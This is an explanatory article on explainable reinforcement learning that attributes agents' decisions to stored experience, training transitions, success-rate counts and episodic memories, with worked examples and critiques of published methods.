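# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents by their stored experience and most influential transitions

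## What it means to explain an agent by its experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to train programs that play games and control robots, and to adjust the language models behind chatbots. Nobody writes the agent's policy (its rules for choosing actions) by hand, and when a neural network stores the policy, nobody can simply read it. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to make these agents understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. Most of that work explains an agent by the form of its policy, the features of its current situation or the outcome it predicts.

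A smaller body of work explains an agent by its experience, the recorded steps from which it learned. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorted 49 representative papers and listed only two that identified influential training points. Several more have appeared in 2025 and 2026.

### A robot and two doors

A robot low on battery stands in a hall with two doors. The right door leads to a weak charger, which gives a reward of 0.4 and ends the trip. The left door leads to a corridor. Entering the corridor earns no reward, but a strong charger at its far end gives a reward of 1. The robot's location is the state, and going through a door is an action. A transition is one recorded step, made up of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, such as (hall, left door, 0, corridor). A trajectory is a sequence of consecutive transitions,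 and an episode is a trajectory that runs from a start state to an end state. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, and a reward two steps away by 0.81. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action and then following a given policy. If the robot always walks on to the strong charger, the left door has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The right door has a Q-value of 0.4, so left is better.

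The robot starts without this knowledge. It begins with a table of zeros and corrects one entry after every step, by the rule of Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here α is the step size, γ the discount factor, r the reward and s′ the next state. The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one that combines the reward just received with the estimated value of the next state. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip, sits in a traffic jam for 25 minutes and then expects 25 more. The driver can move the first estimate towards 50 minutes before arriving. SARSA, which is closely related to Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the formula with the Q-value of the action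 that the agent actually takes next.

With a step size of one half, four episodes might go like this:

| Episode | Route | Q(hall, left) | Q(hall, right) | Q(corridor, ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, then ahead to the strong charger | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | left, then ahead | 0.225 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | right, as a random trial | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | left, then ahead | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.875 |

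After the first episode, the left door still has a value of zero, because the corridor's value was zero when the robot entered it. The charger's reward reaches the hall only on the second trip. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) works through a slightly longer path with a step size of 1, where a final reward of 1 also travels back one state per episode, as 0.9 and then as 0.81. A decision in one place can therefore depend on an experience in another.

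### Where the experience goes

The robot's table reduces seven transitions to three numbers. The 0.45 for the left door doesn't show which trips produced it or in what order they came. If the robot had tried the right door first instead of third, the final table would have been the same. A neural network mixes the effects of transitions further, because each update changes weights that the network uses for many states, and those weights keep no record of the individual transitions.

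Anyone who wants to explain the agent by its experience therefore needs a separate record, and the kind of record limits what they can find out. The simplest kind is an episodic record. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) kept a list of every state-action pair their robot passed through, alongside its Q-values.

Many agents also have a replay buffer, a store of transitions from which the learning algorithm draws small random batches. This lets the agent use each transition several times and breaks up runs of similar neighbouring steps, which can make training unstable. *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay* (2023) describes the buffer as a first-in-first-out queue, in which each new transition pushes out the oldest once the buffer is full. An early experience may therefore have shaped the policy but no longer be in the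 buffer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes classic Q-learning as the limiting case with a buffer of size one, where the agent learns from each transition once and then discards it.

The buffer is used mostly in online reinforcement learning, where the agent learns while acting and its current policy determines which data it collects next. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's treatment records, without further interaction. The dataset is still available after training, so a researcher can remove part of it and retrain the agent.

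A training log is the most detailed record. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) logged every update of a simulated driving agent with a table of Q-values. Each entry held the transition behind the update, the step size, the episode and step, whether the learner or a teacher chose the action, and a label for events such as collisions. This was enough to rebuild the trained table exactly. Logs often hold less detail. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) studied a language model whose training logs held only hashes of its responses, short codes from which the text cannot be recovered. For the response-by-response analysis, Nautiyal had to generate new responses from a saved copy of the model and use them as proxies for the ones that had trained it.

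### Three questions behind one "why"

A person who asks why the robot took the left door may want to know what happened when it did so before. The record shows three trips through the left door, all of which ended at the strong charger. Cruz and colleagues wanted explanations that were this easy to grasp. They argued that a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal is much more useful to a lay user than a Q-value of −0.181 for "left". But their memory-based method keeps these frequencies separate from the learner. The robot picks its actions from the Q-values, and the success rate would be the same if a quite different rule had produced the same trips.

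Or the person may be asking which stored memory the agent is using now. This question makes sense only for an agent that consults a memory while acting, such as a robot that looks up the most similar earlier trip and repeats what worked. The robot with the table doesn't do this, so it would still go left if we erased its whole episodic record.

The last possible meaning is to identify which training data caused the agent to act this way. Neither a frequency nor a lookup is enough to do this. The three arrivals at the charger look identical in the record, but they contributed unequally to the 0.45, and the last contributed nothing because the robot did not enter the hall again afterwards. A lookup shows which memory an agent consulted, but not how the agent came to treat that memory as relevant. Finding the training data behind a decision requires working out how the agent would have turned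 out without them.

All three differ from the most common way of explaining a single action, which is to highlight features of the input. When the state is an image, a saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most. One way to make it is to blur a patch of the image, measure how much the policy's output changes, and repeat this across the picture. Saulières counted 54 papers that explain actions by feature importance, 32 of them with saliency maps. For the robot, such a map might highlight a sign above the left door. This would help identify what the robot responded to, which a list of past trips cannot do, but it would not show how the sign came to matter. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's target, the thing to explain, from its source, the information used to explain it. Saliency maps and training data can share a target while being different sources.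 People can read too much into either, and Milani and colleagues warn that the conclusions people draw from saliency maps are highly subjective.

### Influence by removal

The standard way to ask what a piece of data did is to take it away. Compute some quantity f from the full data D, compute it again without the piece z, and subtract:

$$I_f(z) = f(D \setminus z) - f(D)$$

*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for estimates of a policy's value. A negative influence means that removing the piece lowers the quantity.

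If we remove the robot's first arrival at the strong charger from the log and rerun the other six updates in their original order, Q(hall, left) ends at 0.225 instead of 0.45. Removing the transition halves this Q-value, an influence of −0.225, even though the transition took place in the corridor. Q(hall, right) stays at 0.2, so the robot still chooses left in the hall, and the transition has no influence on that action.

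In a real log, a single transition can change an agent's choice. At one junction, the driving agent of Irfan and colleagues gave steering left and braking a Q-value 6.14 higher than driving straight on with the throttle open. When they skipped one logged experience, a run off the road in training episode 435, the difference became −1.49, so the agent would have driven straight on.

The amount of experience removed also matters. With any one of the robot's three arrivals at the strong charger removed, it still goes left. Removing all three drops the left door's value to zero, and the robot goes right. A method that tests transitions one at a time would therefore miss the combined effect of these three. *TREX* (2026) gives a related reason for working with whole trajectories, which is that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences.

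The effect of removing an experience also depends on what is held fixed. The calculation above kept episodes 2 to 4 as they were. But a robot that had never learned from its first arrival at the charger would have started episode 4 with the left door at 0 and the right door at 0.2. If its earlier choices were unchanged but it chose for itself in episode 4, it would go right and end with 0.3 for the right door and 0 for the left. In that case, the removal does flip the decision. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that an influence question is incomplete until it specifies the unit removed, what happens to the later data and the quantity measured. The robot example supports this with only seven transitions. Irfan and colleagues hold the log fixed and acknowledge that their replay does not model how retraining would change exploration. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026),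 in *RL-IF*, include the changes in later data in their definition of influence.

For larger agents, a researcher can remove the data and retrain. In a setup that Nautiyal reports, a language model received extra reward for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the string "QZXBT". In three runs, retraining without the rewarded responses lowered the share of test prompts answered with the string by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30. Removing the same number of random responses had no effect, which rules out the loss of data in itself as the cause. Retraining for every single transition takes far too much computation, so most methods for neural networks estimate the effect instead. They must also choose which effect to estimate. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each training record on two effects: the change in the probability of a chosen action and the change in a stand-in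 for the agent's expected return. A record can score high on the first and low on the second, for instance if it makes a bad action more likely.

### Explaining a decision and explaining an evaluation

Off-policy evaluation needs separate treatment because it produces a judgement about the agent. It tries to estimate how well one policy, the evaluation policy, would do, using data produced by another, the behaviour policy. Suppose somebody proposes a new treatment rule for a hospital. Trying the rule out could harm people, but the hospital can use its records of how doctors treated patients to estimate how well the rule would do. The doctors' practice is the behaviour policy, and the new rule is the evaluation policy. One family of methods fits Q-values for the new rule to the recorded transitions. Another averages the outcomes of whole recorded trajectories, with more weight on those that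 the new rule would have made more likely.

If the robot's evaluation policy is "always go left", all three recorded arrivals at the strong charger earned 1, so the corridor is worth 1 on average and the policy's estimated value is 0.9. Deleting the first arrival doesn't change this estimate, because the other two also average 1, even though the same deletion halved the Q-value the robot had learned. By contrast, deleting the only trip through the right door doesn't change the robot's choice to go left, but it leaves no data for estimating the value of "always go right".

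A record can influence the estimate of a policy's value without influencing the policy itself, because the evaluation policy is given in advance. Deleting a patient's record may change the estimate of how well the new treatment rule works, but it doesn't change what the rule prescribes. The rule may have come from a medical guideline, without any use of that patient's data. The record's influence measures how much the estimate depends on it. Gottesman and colleagues wanted clinicians to look at influential records because a value estimate that depends heavily on one faulty measurement deserves little trust.

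The literature does not always separate questions about what an agent learned from questions about how sensitive an estimator is. Milani and colleagues classify the method of Gottesman and colleagues as a technique for finding the training points behind an agent's learned behaviour, while Rege classifies it as a question about an estimator's sensitivity and treats that as separate from what a system learned. Rege's classification is better for a policy that is fixed beforehand. The two questions are less distinct for an agent like the robot, which acts on its own Q-values, because a change in an estimate can change the robot's action if it is large enough to reverse the ranking of the doors.

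## Success rates counted from an episodic record

The simplest way to explain an agent's action is to say how often the same action has worked before. In *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019) gave an agent an episodic memory and used it to compute both an action's probability of success in a given state and the number of transitions to the goal. Later papers have mostly used the probability of success.

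### The counting algorithm

Cruz and colleagues printed the algorithm in full in 2020, with SARSA as the learning rule. Besides the Q-values, it needs two tables with an entry for every state-action pair. The total count, $T_t$, is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The success count, $T_s$, is how many of those times were part of an episode that reached the goal. Each episode goes like this:

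1. Start with an empty list.
2. Take an action, add the state-action pair to the list, and add 1 to the pair's total count.
3. Observe the reward and the next state, choose the next action, and update the Q-value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends, either at the goal or in a state that counts as failure.
5. If the episode ended at the goal, go through the list and add 1 to the success count of every pair on it. Otherwise leave the success counts alone.
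6. Divide one table by the other:

$$P_s(s,a) = \frac{T_s(s,a)}{T_t(s,a)}$$

The robot with two doors went left three times and reached the strong charger each time, so the left door's success rate is 3/3. The right door's rate is 0/1 if only the strong charger counts as success, and 1/1 if either charger does. Someone has to define success before counting, and the sizes of the rewards don't affect the rates.

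The list records an action every time the agent takes it, even within one episode, so the ratio counts visits rather than episodes. If the robot waits in the hall nine times during a trip that succeeds and once during a trip that fails, waiting scores 90%, although only half the trips succeeded. The ratio is 0/0 for an action the agent has never tried, and the printed algorithm has no rule for that case.

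### From a ratio to a sentence

In lecture slides on the 2019 work, Cruz, in *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, gives these values for one state of a small grid world:

| Action | Q-value | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| down | −0.181 | 73.6% |
| right | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| up | −0.998 | 0% |
| left | −0.998 | 0% |

The answer to a "why" question uses one number from the last column, here the 73.6% for going down. The answer to a "why not" question compares two numbers. The agent did not go left because left has no chance of success, while down has a 73.6% chance. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, later asked 228 people to rate explanations like these.

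The word "because" is not quite accurate here, since the agent chooses by Q-value. In this state, success rates and Q-values rank the actions in the same order, but in other states they may not. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 10 and the agent reaches it half the time, while another gives a reward of 1 and the agent always reaches it. The agent will go for the first, and the explanation produced from the template will be that it preferred a 50% chance of success to a 100% chance.

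### Six rooms

In the main test in the 2020 paper, a simulated robot starts in room 0 and has to find a table in room 5, which it can reach by two symmetric routes. Each room along the way also has an exit that takes the robot off the level and ends the episode. The robot earns 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the level. In every room it can take the left door, take the right door or stay. Cruz and colleagues trained 20 agents for 300 episodes each, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a rule that favours actions with high Q-values but still tries the others.

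After 50 episodes, the success rates in room 0 were 48.09% for the left door, 70.46% for the right door and 64.24% for staying. The robot could therefore explain that it went right because right had the best chance of success, even though the two routes are mirror images and neither door was better. The agents had practised the right-hand route more and were still making mistakes on the left-hand one. By episode 300 the three rates had converged.

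In a second version, each action had a 90% chance of producing the intended result. After 50 episodes, the order had reversed, and the success rates were 68.99% for left, 51.02% for right and 58.65% for staying. Cruz and colleagues attribute the reversal to which route the agents happened to explore first, not to the random transitions. That seems right, though it's a bit surprising that the effect of chance early exploration remains after averaging over 20 agents.

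So the sentence is true of the agent's record, but a lay user could easily take it as a fact about the building. Cruz and colleagues give a related warning that explanations from early in training may be wrong and still sound coherent, and a user may then trust the robot too much.

### Two substitutes for the count

The same paper offers two ways to get a success probability without an episodic memory. One is to learn it alongside the Q-values, in a second table with its own update:

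$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha \left[ \varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a) \right]$$

This is the SARSA rule with two changes. It replaces the reward with a success flag φ, which is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. It also drops the discount factor, so a success 20 steps away counts as much as one on the next step.

The other substitute computes the probability from the Q-value itself. If the only reward is a final one, $R^T$, and it lies n steps ahead, then the Q-value is roughly $R^T\gamma^n$. Anyone who knows the Q-value can solve for n and get an estimated distance to the goal. Cruz and colleagues then turn the distance into a probability by rescaling it:

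$$\hat{P}_s = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1\right)$$

Cruz and colleagues set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The researcher supplies σ, the share of random transitions. Cruz and colleagues chose the ½ and the 1, which no law of probability requires, so that the curve would resemble the results of the other two methods.

The methods were compared by the mean squared error of each substitute against the counted rate in room 0. The control was the counted rate with 20% random noise.

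| Method | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliable transitions* | | | |
| Learned | 0.0117 | 0.0110 | 0.0178 |
| From Q-values | 0.0095 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
| Noisy control | 0.0187 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 |
| *10% random transitions* | | | |
| Learned | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| From Q-values | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| Noisy control | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

The square roots of the substitutes' errors range from about 7 to 13 percentage points. The Q-value formula is closest to the count in every case, and the learned probability does slightly worse than the noisy control in one case.

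Closeness to the count is a questionable standard, though, because the count always includes early failures. The learned probability moves towards each new result, so it soon reflects the agent's current behaviour. In room 1 of the random version, after 300 episodes, the success rates for moving right (towards the table) were 86.91% by counting, 93.75% by learning and 85.93% from the Q-value. Cruz and colleagues regard the count as the most accurate and attribute the higher learned values to the missing discount. But a probability of success shouldn't include a discount, and old failures in the count could produce the same gap.

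Moving left in room 1 takes the robot off the level. The move works as intended 90% of the time, so the true chance of success can't be above 10%. Only the estimate from counting, 4.76%, is below that limit. Learning gave 14.60% and the Q-value formula gave 22.67%.

### Testing the Q-value formula

The formula did well in the six rooms because the routes there are short. It converts any Q-value between 0.6 and 1 to a probability between 89% and 100%, which is where a trained agent's success rate would be anyway. On longer routes, it can underestimate the chance of success. If an agent is certain to reach a final reward of 1 that is 20 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9, its Q-value is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12, and the formula gives a 54% chance of success. At 44 steps, it gives zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, it gives 96% for the same 20-step route, although the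 agent behaves the same way.

The formula can also overestimate the chance of success. An action with a 50% chance of earning 1 on the next step, and otherwise nothing, has a Q-value of 0.5, which the formula converts to 85%. If failure instead earns −1, as it does in the six rooms, the same action has a Q-value of 0, and the formula gives a probability of 0. A Q-value combines the chance of success with the delay and size of the rewards, so no fixed formula can recover that chance from the Q-value alone.

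This matters because the formula is what researchers used for harder tasks. Cruz and colleagues applied it to a robot arm that sorts six objects onto two tables, with a camera image as its state. After training, the arm could explain that it grabbed an object because this gave a 59% chance of sorting everything, against 38% for moving left. But they did not compare the 59% with how often the arm sorted all the objects.

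There is reason to doubt the 59% figure. Sorting each of the first five objects earns a reward of 0.4 and sorting the last earns 1, for a total of 3. A flawless arm that sorts an object every third step would have a Q-value of about 1.12 at the start, and the formula would give it only a 79% chance of success. The network couldn't have produced that Q-value, because its final softmax layer forces the outputs for the four actions to add up to 1. The Q-value of about 0.45 behind the 59% is therefore closer to a relative preference for one action than to an expected reward.

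Q-values are easy to compare with outcomes. In *MemRL* (2026), where an agent learns a Q-value for each stored memory, the measured success rate rose from 21.5% in the lowest group of Q-values to 88.1% in the highest. This correlation doesn't make a Q-value a probability of success.

Three later tests of the formula lacked such a comparison, and each had to alter the formula or its inputs. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) applied it to the video game Space Invaders, replacing the final reward with the largest reward for a single step. All nine of their agents learned to destroy the alien swarm, but the estimated probability of success at the start of the game was between 67.8% and 68.8% for every action. They acknowledge that such similar numbers make it hard to answer "why not" questions. The level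 of the percentages is also arbitrary. The percentages are consistent with a maximum reward of 30, the value of a ship in the top row, but the game also has a bonus ship worth 200. With 200 in the formula, the same Q-values give about 27%.

Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox. Some of its Q-values were negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so they rescaled the Q-values in each state to run from just above zero to the maximum reward before taking logarithms. This pushes the estimated probability of success for the highest Q-value in a state towards 100%, however low that value was originally. They admit that a drone that had failed to learn the task could still show high probabilities of success.

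In *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tried both substitutes on a car-racing game. A network that learned from the success flag got stuck at 0.6. They replaced the flag with the ordinary discounted reward and squeezed the output into the range from 0 to 1, which gave an average of 75% at the end of training. The Q-value formula, with a similar rescaling, gave 62%. They describe both figures as the agent's probability of finishing the track, but the figures can't both be right, and after these changes neither calculation involves finishing the track.

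### Tasks made of sub-tasks

Counting extends more easily to tasks with several stages, as long as there are few states. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, used a grid of 100 cells in which a spaceship must escape a cluster of black holes, pick up a shield and then fly into a wormhole. They trained the three stages separately, for 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 episodes, and kept a table of success rates for each, so an explanation can refer to the current stage. In one cell near the black holes, the explanation for going down is that it gives a 60% chance of escape, against 25% for going left.

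Muñoz and colleagues also averaged the three tables to get a success rate for the whole mission, but the average isn't the probability of completing it. If the stages succeed 60%, 80% and 90% of the time, independently of each other, the mission succeeds 43% of the time, while the average is 77%. Averaging also spoils correct entries. A ship that has the shield and is next to the wormhole is certain to get home by flying in, and the third table gives this move 100%, but the averaged table has no 100% anywhere. Muñoz and colleagues missed that the problem is the state, which is only a cell number and leaves out whether the ship has the shield. They read the missing 100% as a sign that no single action guarantees success, since a ship without the shield would explode. One table over cells and shield status, with success counted only at the end of the mission, would have given the rate they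 wanted.

### What the count measures

The method counts successes from the agent's behavior during training, including its random trials, so the spaceship's 60% is lower than the success rate of the best route it learned. From that cell, the best route goes down twice and always escapes. While learning, however, the ship often tried something else in the second cell and fell into a black hole.

The ratio also pools all of training. Suppose an action led to success in 20 of its first 100 tries and in 95 of its next 100. The ratio is 115/200, or 57.5%, which is far from the success rate in either set of tries. A user who wants to know what the robot can do now would learn more from the last 100 tries, or from new trials with learning switched off.

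Pooling does more harm when the explanation compares two actions. Suppose the left and right doors both lead to success 20% of the time early in training and 95% of the time later on. If the robot takes the left door 80 times early and 20 times late, the pooled success rate for that door is 35%. If it takes the right door 20 times early and 80 times late, the pooled rate is 80%. The robot would then explain that it avoids the left door because of its poor chances, even though the doors differ only in when the robot used them.

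Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, studies the same ratio for an AI agent's memories. The agent keeps two counters for each memory, one for the successful tasks in which it retrieved the memory and one for the failures. Simsek proves that the ratio converges to the true probability of success given that the agent retrieved the memory, assuming that this probability stays constant. A learning agent violates this assumption because its probability of success is meant to rise. Simsek also stresses that the ratio measures association, not causation. In a simulation where the agent retrieved some memories mainly for hard tasks, the correlation between the ratios and the memories' real usefulness was about −0.33 overall and about +0.14 among hard tasks alone.

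Staying in room 0 leaves the robot where it was, so it can't bring the table any closer. It still scored 64.24% after 50 episodes, well above the left door, because the robot usually went on to find the table. Every action on a successful path gets the same credit, whether it helped, did nothing or was a mistake that the robot later made up for.

Simsek's recommendation to keep both counts, not only their ratio, applies directly here. Eight successes in ten tries and 80 in 100 are both 80%, but the second deserves far more confidence. This matters most for "why not" questions, because they concern the actions the agent has tried least. A robot's estimated chance of success for going left is 0% whether it tried once and failed or tried 500 times and failed all 500 times.

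### Limits of scale

Counting works only if the agent returns to the same state often enough to build up a rate. This happens in a grid of 12 or 100 cells but hardly ever with camera images, where a slight change in the light or in an object's position makes a new state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) notes that visit counts are almost always zero in practical settings and proposes a pseudo-count instead. A model assigns a probability to each state, and the rise in that probability after one more visit indicates how many visits the state has effectively had. Success rates could be estimated in a similar way, but they would then depend on which states the model treats as alike.

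Cruz and colleagues did not use the count in their sorting task because the states could not be put in a table. They also cite its memory use as a reason to replace it. They estimate that memory use grows with the product of the number of states, the number of actions, the average episode length and the number of episodes. For six rooms, three actions and 300 episodes, assuming five steps per episode, the product is 27,000.

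The printed algorithm needs nothing like this. It empties the list at the start of every episode and carries over only the two tables of counts. In the six rooms, that means storing 36 numbers plus a list of about five entries. Even a log of every step would have only 1,500 entries, since its size depends on the number of steps, not states. The learned substitute needs one extra table instead of the two needed for counting, so it saves very little memory.

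Emptying the list also discards the record of individual trips. The tables keep the 73.6% success rate for going down, but a user who wanted to see one of the failures, or to check whether they all came in the first week of training, would need the full log.

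## Memories the agent draws on while acting

Some agents choose each action by looking up what happened in similar situations before, unlike the agents in the previous section, which never used their success rates to choose actions.

### Acting by lookup

*Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that stores, for each state and action, the highest total reward it has ever collected from that point on. In a state it has met before, the agent takes the action with the highest stored reward. In a new state, it estimates each action's value by averaging the rewards stored for that action in the most similar states, using 11 states in Atari video games and 50 in three-dimensional mazes.

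This method would work well for the robot with two doors. After its first trip, the entry for the left door would already be 0.9, whereas under Q-learning it was still zero. The robot could also explain its choice immediately by showing the trip behind the 0.9, because the lookup identifies which memory mattered.

That only works when the current state has an exact match in memory. In five Atari games, the share of state-action pairs with an exact match ranged from about 10% to 60%. In the mazes it was below 0.1%, so nearly every estimate was an average over 50 memories, each contributing 2%. The stored maximum also never falls, so one lucky result can determine the agent's choices long afterwards. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the agent seek risks when outcomes are random. An explanation that cites the lucky result would correctly identify why the agent acts as it does,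 but it would make a poor choice look well founded.

*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) replaced the maximum with an estimate that can fall as well as rise, and gave closer memories more weight. Its agent holds up to 500,000 memories per action and uses the 50 nearest to the current state. If one of these matches that state exactly and the other 49 lie at a distance of 1, the match gets 95% of the weight, so that one memory can explain the action's value. If all 50 are equally far away, each gets 2%, and the explanation needs all of them.

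The value stored in each memory here combines 100 steps of reward with a further estimate that the agent looked up in other memories, so even a single memory isn't a plain record of an event. A neural network learns the measure of distance, so the lookup can't show why two screens count as similar.

### A network and a small map

In *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2020) used far fewer memories. Their method, complementary temporal-difference learning, is named after a theory that the brain has one system that slowly learns general patterns and another that quickly stores particular events. The slow system is a neural network. The fast one is a self-organising map, a small grid of units that each store a position in the state space and an estimated value for each action there. The map had 36 units for grid worlds of 100 cells.

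At every step, the agent does the following:

1. Estimate each action's value with the network.
2. Find the unit whose stored position is nearest to the current state, and read its values.
3. Turn the distance d to that unit into a weight, $\eta = e^{-d^2/10}$, which is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.
4. Mix the two estimates: $Q = \eta\,Q_{\text{map}} + (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{network}}$.
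5. Take the action with the highest mixed value, apart from occasional random trials.
6. Compute the network's temporal-difference error, and move the unit towards the state by an amount that grows with the error.

The last step gradually fills the map with states where the network's estimates are poor. An error of 1 moves the unit 1.7% of the way to the state, while an error of 0.1 moves it 0.1% of the way. A "memory" in this map is therefore the position a unit reaches after many high-error visits. It may lie between two cells, where the agent has never been.

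Results from three small mazes support the idea that the map stores exceptions. A standard network without a map did better when the agent only had to walk straight up to the goal, but the combination of network and map did better when Blakeman and Mareschal put penalties in the way. In those mazes, the map's units gathered around the obstacles.

Suppose the network has learned that going up is usually good, and values up at 0.6 and right at 0.4. The nearest memory comes from a cell just below a penalty, and it values up at −0.8 and right at 0.5. The agent's choice then depends on how far away the memory is:

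| Distance in cells | Weight of the memory | Mixed value of up | Mixed value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.67 | 0.49 | right |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.44 | right |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.41 | up |

The network alone would go up every time. The memory reverses this choice as long as it is within about 4.5 cells.

### From a test run to a list

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, turn these memories into explanations. After training, they switch learning off and let the agent do one test run. At each step they record the nearest memory, its value, its weight and the action taken. If a memory appears several times, they keep only the entry with the highest weight. They then drop every entry with a weight of 0.5 or less. This leaves a list of states and actions in the order the agent used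 them.

The paper compares the resulting list to an explanation of how to bake a cake that gives the main steps but leaves out how to crack an egg. In a grid world, the list can be drawn as a few stars along the route, which a reader can follow to the goal.

The 0.5 cut-off selects memories that supplied most of the value estimate, not necessarily those that changed the agent's choice. In the table above, the memory three cells away has a weight of 0.41, so the cut-off would exclude it, even though the agent would have gone up without it. The cut-off would include a memory with a weight of 0.9 even if the network already preferred the same action.

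The distance scale also affects how much the cut-off removes. With the scale from 2020, any memory within 2.6 cells has a weight above 0.5. If 36 memories were spread evenly over 100 cells, practically every cell would have a memory within that distance, and the list would be short mainly because each memory can appear only once. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 or 0.99 shortens the lists, so the number of "key" decisions depends partly on the cut-off the researcher chooses.

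### Giving the lists to new agents

To test the lists, Blakeman and Mareschal gave them to new agents that had not yet learned the task. An agent that comes close enough to a listed memory can copy its action and value. If the agent has its own map, the listed memories can also go into it as entries that training can't change.

They first trained 12 agents on each of two grid worlds for 1,000 episodes and took a list from the best one every 200 episodes. They then gave each of the five lists to a group of 12 new agents. The agents with the final list solved both grid worlds in about 250 episodes. That is close to the earliest one could expect, because the share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first 200 episodes.

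A control group of agents received a list of the same length, with memories picked at random from those the best agent had used in its test run. These agents did slightly worse than the ones whose list was selected by weight, but still learned much faster than agents with no list. So in the grid worlds, most of the benefit didn't depend on selecting memories by weight.

The selection mattered more in the mountain car task, where a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up to a flag and must rock back and forth to gain speed. The agent gets a reward of 100 for reaching the flag and a small penalty for using the engine, so an agent that doesn't find the flag early tends to learn to stand still. Blakeman and Mareschal trained 50 agents, took lists from 20 test runs by the best one, and gave each of 50 new agents one of these lists. The new agents learned faster and got more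 reward on average than the original 50, and agents with randomly chosen memories did substantially worse. The best agent with a list was about as good as the best without one, so the lists made a known solution easier to find but didn't lead to a better one.

Part of this gain comes from copying the best of 12 or 50 agents, since the lists came from that agent and the comparison is with the average of all of them. Blakeman and Mareschal acknowledge that new agents benefit from the whole group's exploration. A useful extra control would have been to give new agents random steps from the best agent's run, with the states and actions as they occurred and no memories involved. If that worked equally well, the map would have added nothing to the gain.

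Agents that received lists taken early in training learned quickly at first but usually ended up with lower rewards. Blakeman and Mareschal conclude that explanations from novices can mislead, which is true if the purpose is to teach the task. But a list from a bad agent could still accurately explain why that agent behaves badly, and an engineer who wanted to fix the agent would need that list. The experiment measures how well the lists teach, so its results don't show how well they explain.

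### Whether the listed decisions are the key ones

Blakeman and Mareschal argue that the memories mark key decision points, because the map stores the states that are hardest to evaluate. But a state can be hard to evaluate without being important. If a penalty follows one cell at random, whatever the agent does there, the network will keep making large errors and the map will store the cell, although no choice depends on it. The map may also omit important states. A robot crossing a narrow bridge may have only one safe action, but once the network has learned this well, there is no error left to keep that state in the map, even if it is the most critical step of the trip.

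Blakeman and Mareschal did not report a direct test of whether the memory changed the agent's action. Such a test would have taken little compute, since it only requires setting the memory's weight to zero at each step of the test run and checking whether the action changes. In the worked example with the memory one cell away, the action would change from right to up, so that memory was decisive.

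A 2020 experiment switched off parts of the method across 50 random grid worlds. Performance fell clearly when the map stopped following the network's errors, and only marginally when the network no longer trained on the map's contents as extra data. These results show that the map helps the agent earn reward, but not which memory changed which action.

Setting a weight to zero would also be a limited test, because it measures only what the memory contributes at that moment. The network learned from the mixed values throughout training, so its parameters now hold some of the information that was once in the map, and deleting the map would not remove it.

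### A memory that doesn't choose the action

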